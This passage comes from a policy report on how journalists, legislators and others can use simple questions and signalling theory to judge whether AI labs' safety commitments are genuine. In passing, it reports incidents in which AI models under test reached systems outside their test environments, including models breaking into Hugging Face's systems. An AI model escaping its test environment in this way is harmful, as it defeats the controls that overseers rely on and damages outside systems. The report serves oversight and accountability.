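# Whether simple questions from outsiders can tell genuine from performative safety commitments at AI labs

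## What AI labs have promised and what an outsider can ask

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, hold back any model whose dangers they cannot control, and let outsiders check some of this work. Most people with a stake in those promises have no access to the models and could not judge the tests even if they did, but they can still ask questions. A reporter at a press conference might ask a lab's chief executive, "What would make you stop?"

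An executive's answer alone shows little about whether a safety commitment is genuine. Most large labs have already published something that will serve as a reply, so executives can describe the danger at which they would stop in the same words whether or not they intend to stop. An executive gives up nothing by saying this, and the point at which the lab would have to stop may be years away. The answer becomes useful when the asker can compare it with other evidence, such as the wording of the company's policy, the date of a launch, or a report that the company promised and never published.

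In this report, shallow external questioning means asking a lab simple questions, without technical expertise or inside access, and checking the answers only against public records.

### Genuine, performative and fragile commitments

A genuine commitment is a promise the lab intends to keep and organises itself to keep, even if that requires sacrifices. A performative commitment is a promise the lab makes mainly for credit, with no intention of making sacrifices to keep it. A fragile commitment is a promise the lab makes sincerely but drops or weakens when keeping it starts to require sacrifices.

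Suppose a lab promises to delay any model that fails a certain safety test. Two years later a model fails it, a rival has just launched a competing product, and a delay would lose the lab much of its market. If the commitment was genuine, someone at the lab has the authority to block the launch and uses it. If it was performative, the managers look for a way to interpret the test so that the model passes, as they always expected to do. If it was fragile, the managers meant the promise when they made it, but they reluctantly launch anyway, perhaps after rewriting it.

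The fragile case is the hardest for an outsider to judge, because the lab's executives are sincere when they make the promise. A questioner who established that sincerity would know what the leaders intend now, but not what they will do under pressures that nobody has yet felt. An insincere lab, meanwhile, may keep its word because doing so took little sacrifice or because the law required it. Sincerity therefore matters to the public mainly as evidence of how a lab will act.

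A lab is a company whose researchers, executives, directors and shareholders may want different things, so the definition of a genuine commitment includes organisation as well as intention. In this respect, "Who can block a launch?" is a better question than "Do you take safety seriously?", because the people who answer today may have left by the time their intentions matter.

### What a safety framework is

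An outsider would naturally look for a lab's answer to "What would make you stop?" in its safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests its frontier models (the most capable of their day) for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025.

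The core promise of such a document is that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. This general form is from a Carnegie Endowment primer, whose author helped develop the idea and encouraged companies to adopt it. The frameworks call capability X a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards or a halt. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

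Finding out whether a model has crossed such a line is hard. In the ideal experiment, described in the Carnegie Endowment primer, novices with some money and basic equipment would try to produce and release a weapon with the model's help, while a control group tried without it. That experiment is too dangerous to run, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. They reason that a model that does badly on these would be little help with a weapon. But a model that fails under one set of prompts may succeed under another, or with better tools. Whether the promise takes effect therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers try, and they usually work for the lab.

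The frameworks also differ in what a lab promises to do when a model reaches a threshold. Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk. OpenAI promised not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and to apply safeguards during development at the more severe "Critical" level. In its first framework, Google DeepMind promised to "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", and the last option would allow it to continue. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for deployment, Nvidia and Magic only for development, and Cohere had neither. An outsider can usefully ask a lab that agrees it would "stop" whether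 it would stop selling the model or stop building it, since the word could mean either.

A framework covers models in general. For a particular model, the lab publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) with the model to report its tests and safeguards. A reader with no technical training can at least check whether a card exists, whether it came out on launch day, and whether it covers the dangers named in the framework.

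External evaluators, such as METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, are organisations outside a lab that test its models or review its safety claims. They can see things the public cannot, but usually only with the lab's cooperation. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

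### The promises from 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint promises on 21 July 2023, in voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Davis Wright Tremaine's legal summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists new security testing, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), watermarks for AI-generated sound and images, and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight, but the government did not assign anyone to check compliance. Outside researchers later scored the companies on their own initiative.

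Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company made its own promises and remained free to change the text, as Anthropic, for one, has done repeatedly.

The practice became a joint undertaking on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. They also promised accountable governance and public transparency, and agreed to have frameworks in place by a summit in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later. The commitments did not provide for an inspector, but anyone can begin checking compliance by counting the published frameworks.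 Twenty companies had signed, and METR found twelve published frameworks ten months after the deadline.

Legislators then turned part of this into law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, including an account of how it sets and assesses its thresholds. A company that ignores its own framework therefore breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report serious incidents, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

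Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, but the EU's AI Act binds them either way. Signing is a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model in question has not yet reached. Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets the thresholds, so the authorities are largely holding companies to thresholds the companies chose themselves.

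Federal arrangements in the United States have stayed voluntary. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 invited developers to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattack, but gave the government no power to approve or block a launch. In August the White House convened the leading labs to clear up confusion over its rules for frontier models. The resulting rulebook is private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so an outsider cannot compare a company's conduct with the rules.

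### The White House accord of September 2026

The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public agreement that President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI of any kind. The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX and appears as SpaceX in later announcements. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch at which the others agreed the text, but their companies did not sign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises Semafor and Politico reporting that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was the chief architect and circulated the draft beforehand. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

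The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out in order:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
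3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Hacking was mentioned because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

The company runs the first two layers of checks, hires the third and draws the fourth from its own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, was more satisfied, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI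 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The original accord had no timetable, but the six companies accepted one on 3 December when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies made a weaker commitment on board review. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that second date to review compliance, in the White House's words as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external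 auditor*. The timetable sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

Even so, the timetable gives outsiders a date from which they can check, which most earlier promises lacked. From 1 January 2027, anyone can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor and, if so, which one. The follow-up questions are about as simple: what may the auditor see, when will it report, and will the public be able to read the result?

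### Who asks, and what they can do with an answer

Journalists can report that a question went unanswered. After the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the British government department in charge whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access to models before release. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", and readers could see which part of the question it had not answered. Journalists can use the same technique with AI labs.

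Legislators can call executives to testify and write an answer into law, as California did with the promise to publish a framework. They can also ask a company whether it would accept a legal duty to do what it already says it does. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal rules, which would put recent and pending state AI laws into federal law, gives them a basis for asking. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines this proposal.

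A company's lawyers check its statements to investors with particular care, because buyers of its shares can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market flotation that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A shareholder can compare such passages with the company's public promises, raise any mismatch with the directors, and sell if the explanation is poor.

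Job applicants can question people who work at the lab, often in private. They can ask who has the power to delay a launch and whether anyone ever has. The lab suffers a small but real loss when a skilled candidate turns down an offer over the answer. But applicants want the job, so they have a reason not to press too hard.

Campaigners can put the same questions to every company and publish the replies side by side. They can also sue, which can force a company to hand over internal documents that its press office would not release in reply to a letter. After OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging a breach of computer fraud law.

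## When an answer separates a sincere lab from an insincere one

Most answers that outsiders get from AI labs sound reassuring. The less often an insincere lab would give the same answer, the more it should reassure them.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strong an answer is as evidence. It is the probability that a genuine lab would give the answer, divided by the probability that a performative one would. The asker multiplies their initial odds that the lab is genuine by this ratio to get new odds.

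Suppose a reporter thinks a lab is as likely to be genuine as performative, so the odds are 1 to 1. She asks, "Do you have a safety plan?", and 98% of genuine labs and 95% of performative ones would say yes. (These percentages, like those in the examples below, are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones.) A yes multiplies the odds by 98/95, or about 1.03, which raises the probability that the lab is genuine from 50% to about 51%.

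Suppose she had instead asked, "May your evaluators publish without your approval?" If 50% of genuine labs and 10% of performative ones would say yes, a yes is five times as likely from a genuine lab, and it raises her estimate that the lab is genuine from 50% to 83%. A no lowers it only to 36%, because half of the genuine labs would also say no, perhaps to protect trade secrets or to avoid publishing details about weapons.

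| Question | Genuine labs saying yes | Performative labs saying yes | Chance the lab is genuine after a yes | Chance after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have a safety plan? | 98% | 95% | 51% | 29% |
| May your evaluators publish without your approval? | 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |

Genuine and performative labs would say yes to the publishing question at clearly different rates, which makes a yes a separating answer. Both would usually say yes to the safety-plan question, so a yes there is a pooling answer. A no about the safety plan would be quite damning, but at these rates the reporter would hear one from only about one lab in thirty.

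The starting odds also matter. A sceptic who gives the lab a 20% chance of being genuine should move to 56% on hearing that its evaluators may publish freely. She and the reporter can agree on how strong this evidence is and still disagree about how likely the lab is to be genuine.

Fragile commitments complicate the calculation. Suppose the reporter thinks the lab is equally likely to be genuine, fragile or performative. Fragile labs are sincere when they answer, so assume they say yes as often as genuine ones. After a yes to the publishing question, the chance that the lab is performative falls to 9%, and the chances that it is genuine or fragile rise to about 45% each. Insincerity is now unlikely, but she still can't tell whether the lab will keep its promise under pressure.

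Multiplying the ratios of several good answers overstates the evidence when the questions overlap. Suppose the reporter also asks, "Can your outside testers criticise your models in public?", and that this question would have a ratio of 5 on its own too. Multiplying gives odds of 25 to 1, or 96%, which is too high because the two questions are nearly the same. A performative lab that has decided to say yes about publishing will usually say yes about criticism, since the same press officer is drafting both replies from the same paragraph.

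The reporter should multiply her odds by the new answer's likelihood ratio among labs that already gave the earlier answer. Suppose that, of the labs that said yes about publishing, 95% of the genuine ones and 80% of the performative ones would also say yes about criticism. The ratio is then only 1.19, so she should move from 83% to 86%. She would learn more by asking about something with a different cause, such as why the last system card came out late.

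No outsider can look these rates up, because nobody has a list of which labs are genuine. One rough check is to ask every lab the same question. If they all say yes, the answer doesn't help anyone choose between them. Another check is to ask what an insincere lab would lose by saying yes.

### Cheap talk

An insincere lab loses almost nothing by saying it has a safety plan. The answer is cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) give private diplomatic assurances as a standard example of cheap talk. They ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Much, but not all, of the theory also applies to a lab trying to convince the public.

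Cheap talk can sometimes be informative. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled how much a listener can learn from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ slightly from the listener's. They found that the listener can believe the speaker only about broad categories. These categories become broader as the two sides' interests diverge, until the listener learns nothing.

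A simple version of their model can describe a lab and a regulator. Suppose the danger of a new AI model is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The regulator wants precautions that match the danger, the lab wants precautions 0.1 lower, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the precautions taken and those it wants. The regulator can't trust an exact figure from the lab, because the lab would understate the danger.

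The lab can still truthfully report whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator then sets precautions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A lab whose model is at exactly 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it has no preference between them. Any lab with a more dangerous model prefers to say "above", because 0.35 would be too lax even for the lab. But if the lab wants precautions 0.25 lower than the regulator does, the regulator can't trust even this rough report.

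An outsider should give more weight to an answer that goes against the lab's interest. "No, we haven't tested for that" is better evidence of sincerity than "Yes, we test thoroughly", although both are only statements.

Warnings of danger are harder to judge because a lab may gain from saying that its model is frighteningly capable, which can advertise the model or persuade rivals to slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, considers two competing labs that each have private evidence of danger and must decide whether to share it. Sharing evidence selectively to make a warning sound more severe can undermine trust in all the shared evidence, and a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently. Members of the public are far from being able to do so, but they can reasonably trust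 an embarrassing admission, such as a missed deadline, more than an alarming one that also makes the product sound powerful.

Answers that are easy to give also become less informative as people learn which ones are rewarded. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research on online freelance platforms, where workers could state for free how many hours a week they were available. At first this helped employers, and workers who reported high availability got more invitations and contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed 30 hours or more, regardless of how busy they were. Those workers were then barely more likely to accept an invitation than workers who claimed less time.

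A good question about AI safety could stop separating sincere labs from insincere ones. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit ethical commitments cannot signal ethical intent on their own, because they must reliably accompany ethical behaviour, and that senders may start to game a signal once they know it brings rewards. If reporters began scoring labs on whether evaluators may publish, a performative lab could grant the right but delay publication by two years, and reporters would then have to ask about the delay as well.

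### Spence's condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a signal can resist this kind of imitation. Being believed must be worth the burden of sending the signal for a sincere sender but not for an insincere one.

His example was education. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe to be productive and 1 to everyone else, so being believed is worth 1. Suppose also that studying is twice as hard for less productive workers. If a degree takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for a productive worker and 1.5 for a less productive one, only the productive worker will take it, and employers can rely on it even if the course teaches nothing useful. If the degree is easier, at 0.4 and 0.8, both kinds of worker will take it and employers learn nothing from it. If it is harder, at 1.2 and 2.4, neither kind will take it.

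Even a signal that requires a large sacrifice is useless if it requires the same sacrifice from sincere and insincere senders. From here on, "costly signal" therefore means a statement or act that requires a greater sacrifice from an insincere sender than from a sincere one.

Generative AI can remove the difference between a sincere lab's answer and an insincere one's. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, notes that signals inform employers because they take knowledge and effort to produce, and that generative AI makes them much easier to produce. A long, well-argued letter from a lab therefore no longer shows even that someone knowledgeable spent an afternoon on the question, especially if the lab makes software that can write such letters.

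### A promise with a penalty

A lab usually gives up little by making a promise. The penalty comes later, if the lab breaks the promise and someone holds it to account. A performative lab is more likely to face that penalty, which can supply the difference between sincere and performative labs that Spence's condition requires.

Suppose a lab that makes a safety promise and is believed gains 10, through customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. Suppose also that a genuine lab has a 10% chance of later breaking the promise, a performative lab has an 80% chance, and the penalty is 20. The genuine lab then expects to lose 2 and the performative lab 16. Only the genuine lab gains by promising, so the promise distinguishes it from the performative one.

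With a penalty of 5, the expected penalty is 0.5 for the genuine lab and 4 for the performative one, so both promise and the public can't tell them apart. In this example, any penalty between 12.5 and 100 would separate them. Below 12.5 the performative lab also promises, and above 100 even the genuine lab is deterred.

A lab deciding whether to make a promise weighs the penalty it expects for breaking it. If outsiders notice and punish only one broken promise in four, a nominal penalty of 20 has the same effect as a certain penalty of 5, which is too small to stop the performative lab from promising. Checking launch dates against old announcements catches past offenders, and it also makes the next promise more informative by raising the chance of detection.

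Competition can lead a genuine lab to break its promise or refuse to make one. Suppose a rival's progress raises the lab's chance of breaking its promise from 10% to 40%. With a penalty of 20 for breaking it, the expected penalty is now 8, so the lab still promises, but it will break its word four times in ten. At 60%, the expected penalty is 12, and a lab that foresees this will decline to promise. An asker who treats every refusal as an admission of insincerity would misjudge this lab, and the same problem arises with silence.

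Most labs will not predict precisely how likely they are to break a promise. A lab may sign one honestly believing that the chance is 10%, and discover two years later that it was 60%. The penalty for breaking the promise did separate this lab from the performative ones when it signed, but its commitment was fragile.

The example has so far treated the chance of breaking a promise as fixed, but a lab can consider the penalty before it decides. If launching a forbidden model would earn 15, a penalty of 20 is enough to stop even a cynical management. If a competitor's success raises that gain to 30, the same penalty is no longer enough to stop that management. A penalty set years in advance has to exceed what the lab could gain when competition is most intense, and nobody can predict that amount when setting the penalty.

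Recent history fits this pattern. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached stated danger thresholds. This doesn't prove that the labs were sincere at the start, because performative labs would have done the same.

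Not every change to a promise is a betrayal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that if labs could never relax a rule, they could never risk writing a strict one. But he thinks the bar for changing rules should be much higher than it is, especially when the change responds to an event that is about to happen. He also thinks labs must be willing to make real sacrifices to keep a rule, even when it now seems foolish to them.

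### Four kinds of costly signal

A penalty for breaking a promise is only one way to make a signal costly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), by the political scientist Kai Quek, sorts costly signals into four types by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Quek was writing about threats of war. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the same four types to AI.

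| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | What it might be for a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the lab pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise that a court would enforce |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | A large testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Years of fees under a contract it cannot cancel |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the lab recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit with a third party |

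CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down. It gives examples of four types: public commitments to test models (tying hands), investment in testing infrastructure (sunk costs), sustained verification of AI systems (installment costs), and investment in more interpretable models (reducible costs). The definition fits tying hands well, but it fits sunk costs less well, because a lab that has built a testing facility has spent the money whether it backs down or not.

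A burden that stays the same however a party behaves may fail to separate sincere parties from insincere ones. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, since it can exploit the trust later, so it will accept any fixed burden that the restrained state would accept.

The same argument works for labs. Suppose trust is worth 10 to a sincere lab. An insincere lab gets the same 10, plus 15 from breaking its promise at a profitable moment, for a total of 25. If a testing facility costs 5, both labs build it. If it costs 15, only the insincere lab does, and an outsider who took the facility as proof of sincerity would trust only the insincere lab. If it costs 30, neither lab builds it unless it has some other reason to.

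A sincere lab may well have another reason, which is to learn whether its models are safe. If that knowledge is worth 21 or more to the sincere lab and nothing to an insincere one, the facility costing 30 separates them. So safety spending can be good evidence of sincerity when it buys something only a sincere lab would want. Research on making models follow instructions is weaker evidence, because customers pay for obedient models and an insincere lab would fund the work anyway. Patell and Guest make a similar point about the signalling value of research that developers already have reason to do.

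Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising, because how much the lab loses depends on what it does later. A deposit is more practical than a penalty because nobody has to collect the money afterwards. If a lab places 20 with a trustee and gets it back only by keeping its word, it cannot put off the loss by disputing a fine in court for five years. Someone still has to decide when to return the deposit. If the trustee returns it on a fixed date, the lab can wait until after that date to break its word.

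Experiments suggest that audiences don't distinguish much between kinds of costly signal. Quek gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which one country threatens another with war over territory, varying the kind of signal and setting its cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. At the high cost, people found the threat more credible whichever kind of signal they saw, but at the low cost only reducible costs made a difference. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that members of Israel's parliament also took both tied hands and sunk costs as signs of resolve.

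These experiments measured whether people believed threats. The participants may have been reasoning correctly, since sunk costs can in theory separate a country that is ready to fight from one that is bluffing. But if people judge promises of restraint the same way, a lab can impress them by spending heavily on things that an insincere lab would also buy.

### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

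CSET's brief applied its ideas to two companies. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4, then its most capable model. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a product of similar ability. The brief judged Anthropic's delay to be the more convincing signal.

Researchers liked the system card, according to CSET, but OpenAI's other conduct overshadowed it. The company had launched ChatGPT four months earlier without a comparable report, apparently because the underlying model was already in wide use. ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. By waiting, Anthropic had shown that it would risk losing revenue to avoid this kind of corner-cutting. CSET classed the potential loss as an installment cost.

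The comparison is rightly based on what the companies did and gave up, since a document is easier to produce than a delay. But it applies different tests to the two companies. OpenAI's card is weighed against the effects of everything else OpenAI did, while Anthropic gets credit for a single decision.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-4, spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before release, which presumably cost it revenue. The system card discloses that forecasters recruited by OpenAI expected a further six-month delay to reduce the risk of a race. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. That can be read as refusing a larger sacrifice, but a purely promotional document would be unlikely to mention the forecast.

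The race that followed ChatGPT is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI's safety commitments were genuine, because a sincere lab can start a race by accident. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a "research preview" and did not expect the response it got.

Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret than CSET allowed. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how much money a chatbot could make, so the size of the sacrifice is uncertain. A young company might also have waited because its product was unfinished or because it lacked the computers to serve many users. If 60% of genuine labs and 40% of performative ones in its position would have delayed for any reason, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The delay would then raise an asker's confidence that the lab is genuine from 50% to 60%, which makes it useful but far from decisive evidence.

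The label "installment cost" is doubtful as well. In Quek's scheme, an installment cost falls due later whatever the sender does, although he allows for a weaker variety in which the sender might stop paying. Anthropic could have stopped giving up revenue at any moment by launching. Once it did launch, the revenue it had given up was a sunk cost, and the delay did not bind the company in future. After it released the much stronger Claude 3 in March 2024, observers argued over whether it had ever committed not to push the frontier forward.

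Toner sat on OpenAI's board when the brief appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded her over it and told colleagues in an email, later reported by the New York Times, that criticism from a board member carried "a lot of weight". He considered the paper dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as an academic analysis. Altman's worry about the investigation was legitimate, but companies don't choose which of their actions others treat as signals, as Rosenstock observes, and his reaction also showed outsiders some of how OpenAI's management received criticism from the people meant to oversee it.

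System cards have become routine, so publishing one now does little to distinguish a sincere lab from an insincere one. Their contents still vary. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest test results, partly because these depended on Anthropic's internal tools and large computing budgets. It called such practices common across the industry, and found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how it compared models and whether test material had leaked into training data. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page card for a model that it withheld from general release. Withholding the model was a greater sacrifice than publishing the card.

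### Why a sincere lab may struggle to prove it

Even a lab that wants to send a costly signal may have nothing large enough to offer today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A state that gains overwhelming power from AI may no longer care about penalties that would have hurt it before. A weaker version applies to companies. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which may worry a start-up but is trivial for a lab with billions in revenue. If AI makes the leading labs far richer, fines set at today's levels will matter even less.

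Reputation may not fill the gap. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Customers may be equally forgiving of a lab that breaks a safety promise to sell them a better model. But a company remains subject to courts and legislatures, which gives the public a protection it might not have against a state with overwhelming power.

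The other main difficulty Patell and Guest raise is type shift, meaning that the sender may change. New people may take over, or the same people may want different things once power is within reach. A signal that was honest when sent can then become outdated.

They give a formula for how much of this risk a cautious observer can accept. In their model, a rival state can start a preventive war, losing c, or hold back and lose V if a restrained state later turns aggressive. It should hold back only if the probability of that change is at most c/V. In the same way, if society would lose 1 from a safety law and 10 from a lab abandoning its promises, a legislator should pass the law when the chance of a change of heart exceeds 10%, even if she is certain that the lab's present leaders are sincere.

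A lab can respond by giving up the power to change its mind, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might, for example, give an outside body a permanent legal veto over its launches. The next chief executive could not simply reverse this, but outsiders would need to know that the veto covered every powerful model the lab had, including any it hadn't disclosed.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is most concerned with this problem. His standard in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* is that outsiders should have high confidence that a developer will not cause or enable a catastrophe, that its statements about risks and about how people use its technology are complete and accurate, and that outsiders would see signs of a harmful change of plan in time to act. Writing in 2024, he thought no pre-launch testing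 had come close to meeting this standard.

He argues for trying anyway because, without credible signals, a lab that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to cut them too. Labs find it easier to be careful when they can see that others are. But the evidence a lab would need to show may reveal trade secrets, private data or security weaknesses. A sincere lab can therefore have good reasons to withhold the information that would prove its sincerity, which is one reason a no to the publishing question is such weak evidence.

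Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence behind it. He finds an encouraging precedent in arms control, where rival powers learned to allow inspections of their nuclear weapons facilities without revealing all their secrets. He also proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false safety claims, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud. In the penalty example, if such rewards raised the chance of detection from one in four to three in four, the expected penalty for promising would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 for the sincere lab and from 4 to 12 for the insincere one, and the promise would separate them again.

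One abuse that Brundage wants whistleblowers to report is a lab deceptively choosing which model to show its auditors. Outsiders don't need to wait for a global reward scheme to ask a lab who chose the model that the auditor tested and whether it was the one the lab released.

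## What silence and vague answers reveal

A lab that doesn't want to say which model its auditor tested can ignore the question, decline to answer, or give an answer too vague to check. Economists have argued that, under certain conditions, the public should assume the worst about anyone who does this. AI labs only partly meet those conditions, so an outsider has to work out when the argument applies.

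### The unraveling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both study sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. The same reasoning applies to AI labs.

Suppose auditors have given three labs safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Each lab knows its own score and can publish it for free, but cannot lie about it. The public knows the three scores but not which lab received which. Each lab wants to look as safe as possible.

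If three labs have scores of 90, 60 and 30, and the public knows the scores but not which lab has which, it rates each silent lab at the average, 60. The lab with 90 gains 30 points by publishing, so it publishes. The public now knows that the two silent labs have 60 and 30, and rates both at 45. The lab with 60 gains 15 points by publishing, so it publishes too. The public can then work out that the last lab has 30, even if that lab stays silent.

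Economists call this process unraveling. Grossman showed that it happens even with only one seller. He imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". If the label reads "at least six", they can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

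Vague answers deserve the same suspicion as silence. If a lab says that outside experts had "at least a week" with its model, they probably had only a week. In Milgrom's example, a buyer who is told that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to absorb only part of the evidence. The salesman shows the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one shown. If a lab ran 20 safety tests and reported five, with a lowest score of 70%, a reader should assume that the model scored 70% or less on the other 15. The reader can infer this only if they know there were 20 tests, so "How many tests did you run?" is a useful question.

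This argument lets the asker infer facts but not motives. The lab that scored 30 may care deeply about safety and be ashamed of its score. A lab that won't say whether it met a deadline probably missed it, but the asker still doesn't know whether the lab ever intended to meet it.

### Where the argument fails for AI labs

In practice, many sellers stay silent without penalty. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the assumptions behind unraveling and describes how each can fail. Four of these failures matter most for AI labs.

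For silence to reveal a bad record, outsiders must be able to check the answers labs do give. Grossman's argument covers statements such as the number of oranges in a box, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "We have an industry-leading safety culture" is vague in the same way. A lab with a bad record can fill its reply with claims like this and never appear silent. Milgrom's basic model assumes that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no outsider can verify about an AI lab.

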